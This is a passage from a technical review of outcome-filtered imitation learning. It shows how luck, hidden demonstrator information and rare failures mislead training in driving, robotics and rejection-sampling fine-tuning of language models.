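Most of the standard tests for offline learning were almost deterministic, including the two that Paster and colleagues name, the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine and Atari video games. When the same actions always lead to the same result, repeating the actions from a high-return recording produces the high return again, so there is no luck to mistake for skill. A model that would mistake luck for skill in a more random environment can therefore score as well on these tests as one that wouldn't.

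The tests were also easy in other ways. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that their correction made little difference on standard goal-reaching tasks because the data covered actions and goals almost evenly. Data from real use are seldom so balanced. Some benchmarks did show that good coverage matters. On mazes where the data contained useful pieces of routes but few complete ones, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned methods did much worse than value-based ones, even though the environment had no randomness.

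### Newer methods

Much of the later work aims at *stitching*, which means combining pieces of different attempts. Two mediocre attempts may each contain a useful segment, but a return-conditioned model may not find the combination if no single attempt contained both (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace this to fixing a target return at the start and subtracting rewards from it. This ties the model to returns that whole recorded attempts achieved. Their method sets a new target at every step, the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state. The model can then begin like one attempt and finish like a better one. The method outperformed Decision Transformer and RvS in their experiments.

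However, this rule is risky when outcomes depend on chance, because the highest return recorded from a state may be the luckiest one. Given a choice between a sure 0.6 and a gamble that could return 1, the rule would set the target at 1 and the model would always gamble. Liu and colleagues estimate the target with statistical methods that can aim somewhat below the maximum. This would reduce the problem, but the target would still not be an average return.

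According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformer generally set the first target return above the theoretical maximum to push the model toward good behavior, although targets that are much too high or too low reduce performance. No recorded attempt reached such a target, so the formula for π(a|s, g) doesn't apply, and the result depends on how the network extrapolates. Extrapolating from the best attempts is reasonable in a deterministic task, but where chance affects the return, the attempts closest to the target are likely to include the luckiest ones.

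## Easy starts and information the learner cannot see

An attempt can also score well because it started from easy conditions, which raise anyone's score, or because the demonstrator knew something the learner can't see. Easy starts mostly waste data, but hidden information can make a model trained on filtered demonstrations worse than one trained on all of them, even with a yes-or-no test and unlimited data.

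### Easy starts

Suppose half of the recorded drives start on quiet mornings and half in rush hour. Careful drivers score 90 on quiet mornings and 60 in rush hour, while careless drivers score 80 and 50. All four combinations are equally common. A filter that keeps the top-scoring half keeps every quiet-morning drive and no rush-hour drives. The kept drives are half careful and half careless, like the original data, so a model that copies them drives no better on quiet mornings than one that copies all the drives, and it has no examples for rush hour.

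A yes-or-no test does less damage. Success conditioning weights each action by its success rate divided by the average success rate from the same state, so the ease of the start cancels out as long as the state includes the traffic. Hard starts still lose more of their examples than easy ones. If the two are equally common, and 90% of attempts succeed from easy starts but 10% from hard ones, hard starts supply only 10% of the kept attempts.

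One correction is to compare each return with what the start was worth. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, give each attempt a weight proportional to

exp((return − V(s₀)) / α)

where α is a temperature, and they estimate V(s₀) by fitting a regression of returns on starting states. In the driving example the two starts are worth 85 and 55, so careful drives come out at +5 and careless ones at −5 at either time of day. In Pan and Schölkopf's split, subtracting V(s₀) leaves skill plus luck. If nothing after the start depends on chance, only skill remains.

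The argument for this weighting needs that condition. It treats each recorded attempt as a fixed plan that repeats the same actions. In a deterministic environment, the plan earns the recorded return every time, so a policy that mixes the plans in the weighted proportions would earn the weighted average of their recorded returns. When chance affects the outcome, the same plan can earn a different return each time. Hong and colleagues give a minimal counterexample that is almost the same as the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a gamble, but their gamble has a 50% chance of returning 1. With a cut-off at 0.8, the kept records average 1, but the resulting policy earns 0.5 on average.

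They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, using 32 data sets that mixed good attempts with random ones. These are average scores for cloned policies on the eight data sets with 10% good attempts, where 0 is random behavior and 1 is an expert:

| What the policy cloned | Average score |
|---|---|
| All attempts equally | 0.13 |
| The tenth with the highest returns | 0.28 |
| All attempts, weighted by return | 0.82 |
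| All attempts, weighted by return minus V(s₀) | 0.81 |

Weighting helped a lot, but subtracting V(s₀) made no difference, probably because the robots all started in nearly the same position. Both weightings also beat uniform sampling on three control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. This noise is mild and doesn't create the kind of gamble that makes the method fail in the counterexample.

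In a follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested varied starts by cutting the recordings into segments of 10 to 50 steps, which began in many different poses and at many speeds. They used Conservative Q-Learning on differently weighted data. The averages below cover the four robots with 10% expert data, on a scale where 100 is the expert's score.

| Selection | Whole attempts, similar starts | Short segments, varied starts |
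|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.5 | 13.7 |
| Top fraction by return | 66.6 | 38.2 |
| Weighted by return minus V(s₀) | 102.6 | 45.1 |

The researchers point out that a poor policy can earn a high return if it starts close to the goal. They attribute the correction's limited success to bad estimates of V(s₀) from short recordings. But cutting up the recordings also made the attempts shorter and unequal in length, so the drop from 102.6 to 45.1 may reflect more than start-state luck. Across all 32 data sets of this kind, weighting individual steps worked better than weighting whole attempts.

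Filtering within each task is simpler. Engineers keep the best attempts from each starting point and never have to estimate V(s₀). In the driving example, this keeps the careful drives from both times of day. (GRPO's group averages rest on the same comparison.)

The main drawback of comparing attempts from the same start is that it requires several of them. A language model can answer one question 64 times, but recorded drives are harder to compare because no two begin in the same traffic. Luck also has more influence when groups are small. Keeping a fixed number of attempts per task retains failures on hard tasks and drops good attempts on easy ones. Adding a success test removes the failures, but may leave no examples from the hardest tasks.

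### Demonstrators who know the weather

Engineers can correct for an easy start only if the records show what made it easy. Suppose a fast route always succeeds on dry days but only 20% of the time on wet days, while a slow route succeeds 70% of the time in any weather. Dry and wet days are equally likely. The demonstrators can see the weather, and they go fast on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. In 1,000 days, they produce these records:

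| | Fast drives | Fast arrivals | Slow drives | Slow arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dry days | 450 | 450 | 50 | 35 |
| 500 wet days | 50 | 10 | 450 | 315 |
| Total | 500 | 460 | 500 | 350 |

The demonstrators arrive on 81% of days. A learner that can't see the weather would succeed 60% of the time on the fast route (the average of 100% and 20%) and 70% on the slow one, so it should always go slow. If it clones all the drives, it goes fast half of the time and succeeds on

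0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 70% = 65% of days.

If it clones only the arrivals, it goes fast 460/810 = 56.8% of the time and succeeds on

0.568 × 60% + 0.432 × 70% = 64.3% of days.

The filter has moved the policy toward the worse route. The fast route succeeds 92% of the time in the records, but only because the demonstrators knew the weather and mostly took it on dry days. The learner copies the route without knowing whether the day is dry.

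Using the failures as well makes things worse here. A learner that picks the higher of the two recorded success rates, 92% and 70%, will always go fast and succeed 60% of the time. Better demonstrators don't help either. Demonstrators who chose the right route every day would succeed 85% of the time, but a learner that cloned their arrivals would succeed 64.1% of the time.

The guarantee does not apply because the learner does not see everything the demonstrator saw. Russo assumes that the demonstrator draws each action using only the recorded state, so an action's success rate in the data is also its success rate for the learner. Here the recorded state is the same every day, but the demonstrators' choices depend on the weather.

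Hidden weather would be harmless if the demonstrators ignored it, because it would then be ordinary luck, which averages out. Suppose they took the fast route on half of all days, wet or dry. They would record 300 arrivals by the fast route and 350 by the slow one, and filtering would raise the learner's success rate from 65% to 65.4%. If they instead take the fast route on a share p of dry days and 1 − p of wet days, the filter favors that route once p exceeds 62.5%.

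Statisticians call something that influences both a choice and its result, as the weather does here, a *confounder*. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that a learner may be unable to imitate an expert who relies on a hidden feature if that feature leaves no other trace in what the learner observes.

### The effect in a driving simulator

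Developers often train a driving model to imitate a program that reads the exact state of the simulator. The program may brake for a pedestrian whom the model's cameras can't see, or pass close to a car because it knows the car's exact speed. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mismatch hurts the model. They changed a standard program so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the model's camera view, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars. They then trained the same model on data from each program, in equal amounts.

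| Test | Model trained on old program | Model trained on new program | Old program itself | New program itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 routes of about 2 km | 22.5 | 34.1 | 73 | 73 |
| 220 routes of about 150 m | 83.6 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. The two programs drove about equally well, but learners trained on the new one's drives did much better on long routes. Hiding information doesn't account for all of the gain, because the new program was also more cautious. The experiment compared demonstrators and did not test outcome filters. An outcome filter would be unlikely to detect this problem, since drives that rely on information the learner cannot see usually end well.

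The same concern applies to the simulated drivers in Parma. They knew where hidden vehicles were, so they could take a blind bend fast when it was empty. A planner without that information could copy their speed but couldn't tell when it was safe.

### Recording more context

If the records include the weather, the guarantee holds again. Of the drives that arrived, 450 of the 485 on dry days and 10 of the 325 on wet days were fast. A learner that sees the weather and copies these proportions succeeds 83.1% of the time, compared with 81% for the demonstrators.

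Giving the learner the information the demonstrators used works better than anything else tested here, but it requires knowing what they relied on and being able to record it. Experts may act on a sound or a hunch that no sensor captures. Nguyen's team instead took information away from the demonstrator. In the weather example, that gives the 65.4% obtained with demonstrators who ignore the weather. Their actions no longer depend on information the learner lacks, but a learner that can't see the weather can never do better than 70%.

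### Giving the learner the history

Earlier events can supply missing context, as when a skid shows that the road is wet. History also helps when demonstrators differ only in their habits, because habits don't change how the road responds. But if the demonstrators knew something about the road, their past actions are evidence about it, while the learner's own are not. A model trained only to predict the next action can't distinguish its own past actions from theirs.

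Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so every demonstration succeeds and an outcome filter would keep them all. A model trained on them without that information picks a box at random. Every chosen box in its training data held the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. They call this a *delusion* and distinguish it from confounding in the recorded data, which was the problem in the weather example.

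Language models can make the same error with text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who wrote such sentences usually knew who the author was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and repeats it.

In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. Multiplying the odds by 1/3 and by 6 doubles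 them, so the model is more confident in arm 3 after the loss than it was before the pull.

In one simulated run, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. Two of the three runs shown settled on a wrong arm. In three other runs, the model treated only the results of its pulls as evidence, not the pulls themselves, and all three settled on the best arm.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar five-armed test for 2,000 pulls. In some settings the imitator repeated its first random choice on every pull and was right one time in five, no better than random guessing. Small changes in the settings could make it succeed or fail. It succeeded in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because a less reliable expert's choices carry less information for the model to use wrongly.

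They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner saw only whether it was above or below the target. The cloned policies performed worse when they were also given the last five steps of history, which should have helped. Driving researchers have reported the same problem in models that keep repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command. History did not reduce performance with DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert provides the correct action for the situations the learner reaches.

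### Letting the learner gather its own data

When the learner drives, its choices can't depend on weather it doesn't see. In its own records, the fast route therefore succeeds 60% of the time and the slow route 70%. If it starts from the filtered policy and clones its own successes, each round multiplies the odds of going fast by 6/7. Its success rate rises from 64.3% to 64.7% after one round and 67.8% after ten, and approaches 70% with further rounds.

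Douglas and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a model that repeatedly retrains on its own successful actions loses its delusions and approaches an optimal policy. Decision Transformers trained on simple games also had fewer delusions after retraining. The proof also covers a related error, in which a model chooses moves as if it will play worse later than it actually will. In one card game, three diamonds in a row always win, while starting with a heart wins half of the time whatever follows. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them play a heart later. A model trained on their wins therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then always play two more and win. Exact retraining on its own wins raises that share to a half after one round and two-thirds after the second.

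Fresh data can't replace the missing information, though. In the weather example, the learner can succeed at most 70% of the time, far below the 83.1% it could reach if it saw the weather. The learner must also make the failed drives itself, which may be unacceptable on a public road. Expert labels like those DAgger uses avoid some of these failures, but they wouldn't help here. The experts would recommend the fast route on dry days and the slow one on wet days, and a learner that can't tell the days apart would go fast half the time and succeed 65% of the time.

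In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning to act only from recordings of experts who knew more than the learner as an open problem. Even a data set that contains every possible sequence of events doesn't solve it, because two recordings that look the same may come from experts who knew different things. The learner needs some assumption about what the experts could see.

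## Few demonstrations and rare failures: what a crash-free drive shows

Even when the records are complete, a success is weak evidence of skill if almost every attempt succeeds. Driving is an example, because most careless drives end safely.

### One clean drive

Suppose a careful driver crashes once in 100 drives on average and a careless one crashes five times. A recording of a clean drive is equally likely to come from either of them beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the careful driver made it is

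0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

Each further clean drive by the same driver multiplies the odds that the driver is careful by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so reaching ten-to-one odds takes 56 clean drives. If both drivers crashed a thousand times less often, it would take about 58,000. A crash is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the driver is careless by five. Offsetting one crash takes about 39 clean drives.

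An outcome filter discards this stronger evidence. If each driver makes 1,000 drives, the filter drops 10 of the careful driver's and 50 of the careless driver's, leaving nearly equal numbers, 990 and 950. A model that clones the kept drives crashes 2.96% of the time, compared with 3% for the two drivers together. Filtering therefore closes about 2% of the gap between that combined rate and the careful driver's rate. At the lower crash rates, it would close 0.002%.

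### How many miles show that a car is safe

If the true crash rate is p, the probability of n clean drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 56 clean drives the bound is a little over 5%, so the record still doesn't rule out the careless driver's crash rate at that confidence level.

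The rule doesn't apply to filtered data, which contain no failures because the filter removed them. For example, the 19,000 arrivals from the Parma simulation don't show that the simulated drivers fail less than once in 6,000 drives. To estimate their failure rate, one would need to know how many drives the filter dropped.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. With no failures, the number of miles needed to show with confidence C that the failure rate per mile is at most F is

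n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real cars do fail sometimes, and the required distance is then much longer.

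| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the second row, measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, and 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

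Robotaxis have since covered distances on this scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A difference this large shows up after far fewer miles than a 20% difference would. But at the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance, and even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the first row.

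Ordinary crashes are easier to compare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's roughly 50 million miles, those rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers. But an outcome filter has to choose among individual drives, and neither comparison shows which of Waymo's drives were good.

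### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so they can be used to distinguish drivers after fewer drives. A common measure is *time to collision*, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose the careful driver has a near miss on 10% of drives and the careless one on 50%. One drive without a near miss raises the probability that the driver is careful from 50% to 64%, and four such drives by the same driver raise the odds to more than ten to one. Cloning only the drives without a near miss would lower the crash rate from 3% to 2.4%, if each driver's drives with and without near misses are equally good examples of how that driver behaves.

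*FeaXDrive2* (2026) uses measures like this to train a driving planner. A scene counts as a near-collision if the planner's predicted path touches nothing but fails a time-to-collision check. To correct the planner in risky scenes, the developers accept a demonstration only if it avoids contact, stays on the drivable area and passes the time-to-collision check. It must also make at least half as much progress as the original planner, which excludes cars that stay safe by barely moving. The developers also look for close calls by checking the same scene with a larger car body. If the larger car fails the safety checks but the real one passes, they classify the scene as difficult. The test for acceptable demonstrations excluded only 25 of the 85,109 original scenes, so these measures seem more useful for finding difficult scenes than for removing bad driving.

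A near miss can also happen by chance. If a child runs into the road and a careful driver stops just in time, the time to collision is very short, but dropping that drive removes a good example of emergency braking. Heavy traffic also leads to more near misses whoever is driving, so a filter on near misses favors drives in light traffic, just as a score cut-off does.

Near-miss measures also overlook some dangerous drives. A driver who takes a blind bend at full speed and finds the road empty has no near miss, because there was no vehicle to come close to. Enlarging the car doesn't reveal the danger either. Detecting it requires asking what would have happened if a truck had been there.

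### Separating the driver from the traffic

A driving system can address that question if it models its own behavior separately from everyone else's. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system. It was a response to a problem with models that predict states, actions and returns as a single sequence. When these models look for a sequence with a high return, they can choose one in which other drivers happen to cooperate, which the researchers call *optimism bias*.

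The demonstration used a simulated car following another on a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and the other half it speeds up. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The roughly 100,000 steps of training data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive and sometimes crashed.

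When its target was the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer, the return-conditioned model, crashed every time the leading car braked. When the target was the best recorded controller's average return, it never crashed but drove too cautiously when the road was clear. Trajectory Transformer, which predicts possible continuations and searches for one with a high return, also crashed in some trials when the researchers made its search more aggressive. It had picked futures in which both cars kept going at full speed.

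The researchers' own system trains one model of the driver and another of the world. Each takes a short code as input. A driver code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for a leading car that brakes or speeds up. The system predicts the return for every combination, at most 256 of them, and chooses

the driver code with the highest worst-case return over all world codes

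It carries out the first action of that plan and then plans again. In the braking test, following closely has a bad worst case because one of the world codes makes the leading car brake.

The researchers also tested the methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. For the NoCrash benchmark, they trained on one town and tested in dense traffic in another. The Leaderboard benchmark adds lane changes and highways, and its score combines route completion with collisions and other infractions.

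| Method | Braking test: return | Braking test: trials without a crash | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Separate driver and world models | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
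| Implicit Q-Learning | – | – | 99.0% | 66.5 |

The braking test shows the bias clearly, and separating the models removes it. The CARLA results are less decisive. On NoCrash, the new system's lead over plain cloning is smaller than the variation between its training runs, and Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions, did better than both. On Leaderboard, Decision Transformer with a tuned target scored highest, although finding that target required knowledge of the test conditions. Even with the highest target, Decision Transformer had 1.7 collisions per kilometer, compared with 4.6 for cloning and 1.9 for the new system. Perhaps the bias didn't appear there because a single autopilot supplied the data, so the highest returns didn't come from unusually aggressive drivers.

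Planning for the worst case can mean giving up a much better average. An action that earns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing averages 9, but a planner following this rule would choose a guaranteed 1 instead. The rule also depends on the world model including the dangerous possibilities. If developers train the model only on drives that reached their destination, it may never predict a truck behind the bend.

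More recent robotics research found a related problem in world models that predict video. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. They compared each predicted movement with a simulation of the same actions. For actions the experts had not taken, the mismatch was 1.0 to 3.5 centimeters larger and the predicted video failed visual checks more often. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors. For one model, a combined measure of movement and visual errors fell by nearly half.

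### Picking the best of a few records

When engineers compare policies on small samples and pick the one with the best record, that record also usually overstates how good the policy is. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose ten driving policies all arrive 70% of the time, and engineers test each on 20 drives. The best of the ten results will average 85%, but the winning policy will still arrive 70% of the time on new drives. With 2,000 drives per policy, the best result would average about 72%.

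The winner's curse is worse when some options have fewer tries than others. Suppose the data contain 200 tries of an option that succeeds 90% of the time and two tries of one that succeeds 60% of the time. Both tries of the worse option will succeed 36% of the time, and an engineer who picks the option with the highest recorded success rate will then pick the worse one. Cloning the successes avoids this mistake because it copies frequencies, and the worse option supplies at most two examples against about 180. The failures that a filter discards are useful for estimating success rates, but only if each option has enough tries. Testing the chosen option again on fresh attempts gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

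Scarce data can also keep luck from canceling out of a cloned policy. It cancels out when the model learns how often each action appears among the successes in similar situations, but a flexible model may instead memorize each record. Suppose the data contain one drive through each of 100 similar blind bends, 50 slow and 50 fast, and ten of the fast drivers crash. The filter keeps 50 slow drives and 40 fast ones. A model that treats the bends as alike and takes the more common action always drives slowly, but one that memorizes the kept drives goes fast at 40 of the bends, each time because of a single drive that happened to end well. If it repeats its action at every visit, it risks a crash at those 40 bends each time.

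Stricter filters make this more likely because they leave fewer records. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, approximate the trade-off for a model trained on k demonstrations of T steps each:

error ≈ noise(k) + C × d / (k × T)

Here noise(k) is how much the kept demonstrations differ in what they do in the same situation, d measures the complexity of the model, and C is a constant. Dropping the most erratic demonstrations reduces the first term but increases the second, so the best number to keep is usually somewhere between a few and all of them. The formula assumes that the kept demonstrations still cover the situations the robot will meet.

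Another response is to find more demonstrations. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) adds the recorded paths of surrounding cars to the training data, selecting those whose heading changes most because they show more varied driving. The resulting planner had fewer collisions and better time-to-collision, and it performed competitively with only 10% of the original data. This selection doesn't depend on outcomes. But the recordings don't show what the other drivers could see, so using their paths may also introduce hidden information problems.

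### Choosing among successful robot demonstrations

Robotics teams often have only a few hundred demonstrations, all of them successful. A success filter can't rank these, so researchers have developed other measures.

Kulkarni's team scores demonstrations by how smooth the movement is, because skilled people tend to move smoothly, while hesitation and tremor add rapid changes in speed. On a simulated task in which two robot arms pass an object, training on the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations gave a 16% higher success rate than training on all of them. On a real task of pushing a block, a related measure gave a 20% improvement with half of the data. The scores need no trial runs and are less affected by chance than a final result is. But a risky movement can also be smooth, so the fast driver on the empty road may still score well.

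Simulation offers a more direct test. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of people moving objects as demonstrations. The researchers extract each object's path and have a simulated robot try to reproduce it with several different grasps. They discard the path if every grasp fails, and otherwise they record which grasps worked. This catches errors in the extracted path and movements that the robot can't make. It reveals little about luck, because the simulation attaches the object rigidly to the robot's hand, so the object can't slip.

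Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, rank demonstrations by their estimated effect on the trained robot's success. They first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −1. Then they estimate

influence of a demonstration = average over trial runs of (result × effect of the demonstration on the actions in that run)

The effect is how much the log-probability of those actions would rise if the demonstration had slightly more weight in training. An *influence function* estimates this from the trained model, so the researchers don't have to retrain the model for every demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. The researchers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch.

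In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the others picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every trial. Training on data selected with CUPID gave a success rate of 84% to 88%.

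In another, the robot had to pull out a book, sometimes with a second book stacked on top. The demonstrations happened to pair a white background with a horizontal pull, so against that background the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have. CUPID identified the demonstrations that caused this, and the success rate rose from 44% to 84%. Each percentage comes from only 25 trials, but the improvements are too large to be mostly chance.

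Quality scores did badly on both tasks. The scores were lower for the pick-and-place demonstrations because the movements varied more, so they favored the sliding that failed. On simulated tasks with demonstrators of mixed skill, however, combining CUPID with a quality score worked best. On the two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations did better than a much larger published model. The benefit of filtering depends on the task. An easy lifting task needed only about 15% of its demonstrations, while removing almost any demonstration from a task with a square nut reduced performance.

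CUPID is still affected by luck because it scores demonstrations by the results of individual trial runs. If a run succeeds by chance, the demonstrations that contributed to it get credit. These errors average out over enough runs, and in simulation the rankings became stable after 25 to 100 runs. With fewer, the top-ranked demonstrations may be there by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. CUPID also needs failed runs to identify harmful demonstrations. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 78% chance of completing 25 trial runs without a failure.

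## Language models: right answers from wrong reasoning

A car or a robot can succeed by luck because the world may behave differently next time. A math problem stays the same, but a language model can still get it right by luck, because invalid reasoning sometimes leads to the correct answer. A filter that compares only the final answer with an answer key then keeps the whole solution.

In a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, each corner of a regular octagon is colored red or blue at random. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by the model Qwen2.5-32B, which counts how many of the 256 possible colorings meet this condition.

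| Blue corners | Colorings that work | The model's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the model gives the right probability, 115/256. They cancel so neatly that the model may have memorized the answer from its training data and produced counts to fit it. Either way, a filter on final answers would keep this solution, and training on it would teach the next model to count the same way.

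### From STaR to current training pipelines

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a few worked examples. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a line of reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the attempts with the right answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the kept attempts.
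4. The new model starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, the final model scored 72.5%. A model 30 times as large, trained to give answers without reasoning, scored 73.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning leading to right answers is better than reasoning leading to wrong ones. That is usually true on average, but they warned that tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly produce many poor examples. On CommonsenseQA, a blind guess passes the filter one time in five.

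The filter finds no examples for questions that the model always gets wrong. For these, the researchers gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that leads there, and removed the hint before training. This creates the same kind of problem as in the example of the drivers who knew the weather, because the model that learns from this reasoning won't have the answer that was used to write it.

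The name "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which collects several different correct solutions to each question, for example one that does a calculation in two steps and another that does it in one. Based on a few sample cases, the paper describes the kept solutions as similar in quality to human ones. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) then described repeated sampling and filtering as a form of expectation-maximization, building on Dayan and Hinton. Its method, ReST-EM, draws each batch of solutions from a fixed copy of the previous model. This makes it easier to use with large models than standard reinforcement learning, which updates the model continuously while it produces new attempts.

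Large training pipelines still use the method, often alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world tasks, uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage attempts each question four times, the developers train a fresh copy on the solutions they keep, and the second stage starts from that copy. In mathematics, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering by final answer as a widely adopted way to build training data. Other pipelines replace the answer key with a reward model, a network that scores answers, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) calls this version a common component.

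Some developers overestimate what the answer check can do. *Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model built for an Indian engineering entrance exam. Its developers sampled four solutions per question, kept those whose answers matched the key, and wrote that this "ensures logical correctness". They also kept solutions to questions the model had answered correctly only once in four attempts, where a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

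### How many kept solutions are unsound

Call a solution sound if its reasoning is valid and complete. Suppose a share c of a model's attempts is sound, and the answer check accepts sound attempts with probability u and unsound ones with probability g. (Sound reasoning can still fail the check, for example if the program doesn't recognize an unusual way of writing the answer.) The unsound share of the kept examples is

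(1 − c)g / (cu + (1 − c)g)

Suppose 20% of 1,000 attempts are sound (c = 0.2), and that sound attempts pass 90% of the time (u = 0.9) and unsound ones 10% of the time (g = 0.1). Then 180 of the 200 sound attempts pass, as do 80 of the 800 unsound ones, so 31% of the 260 kept examples are unsound. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gives g = 0.25, so 200 unsound attempts pass and make up 53% of the kept examples.

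The table shows the unsound share for other values, with u still at 0.9.

| Sound share of attempts (c) | g = 0.01 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 4% | 31% | 53% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% | 84% |
| 1% | 52% | 92% | 96% |

In every case, unsound solutions make up a smaller share of the kept examples than of all attempts. In the bottom row, they made up 99% of attempts before filtering. But because the filter amplifies lucky solutions as much as sound ones, most of the kept examples may still be unsound on questions that the model can rarely solve properly, even if bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer.

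Collecting more attempts at the same questions doesn't change these percentages, but checking whether the attempts agree can help. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favors questions for which the kept attempts give the same answer, treating agreement as a sign of reliable reasoning "rather than a lucky guess". Four blind guesses on a four-option question are all correct only 0.4% of the time, so agreement on the right answer is good evidence against guessing. However, this check favors easy questions, and it doesn't catch a faulty method that gives the right answer to a particular question every time.

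### The case that outcome training improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that training on final answers improves reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. Their theorem concerns GRPO, whose group-based scores they divide by the group's standard deviation, σ. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In a large group, the average scores are

sound attempts: (1 − c)(u − g)/σ

unsound attempts: −c(u − g)/σ

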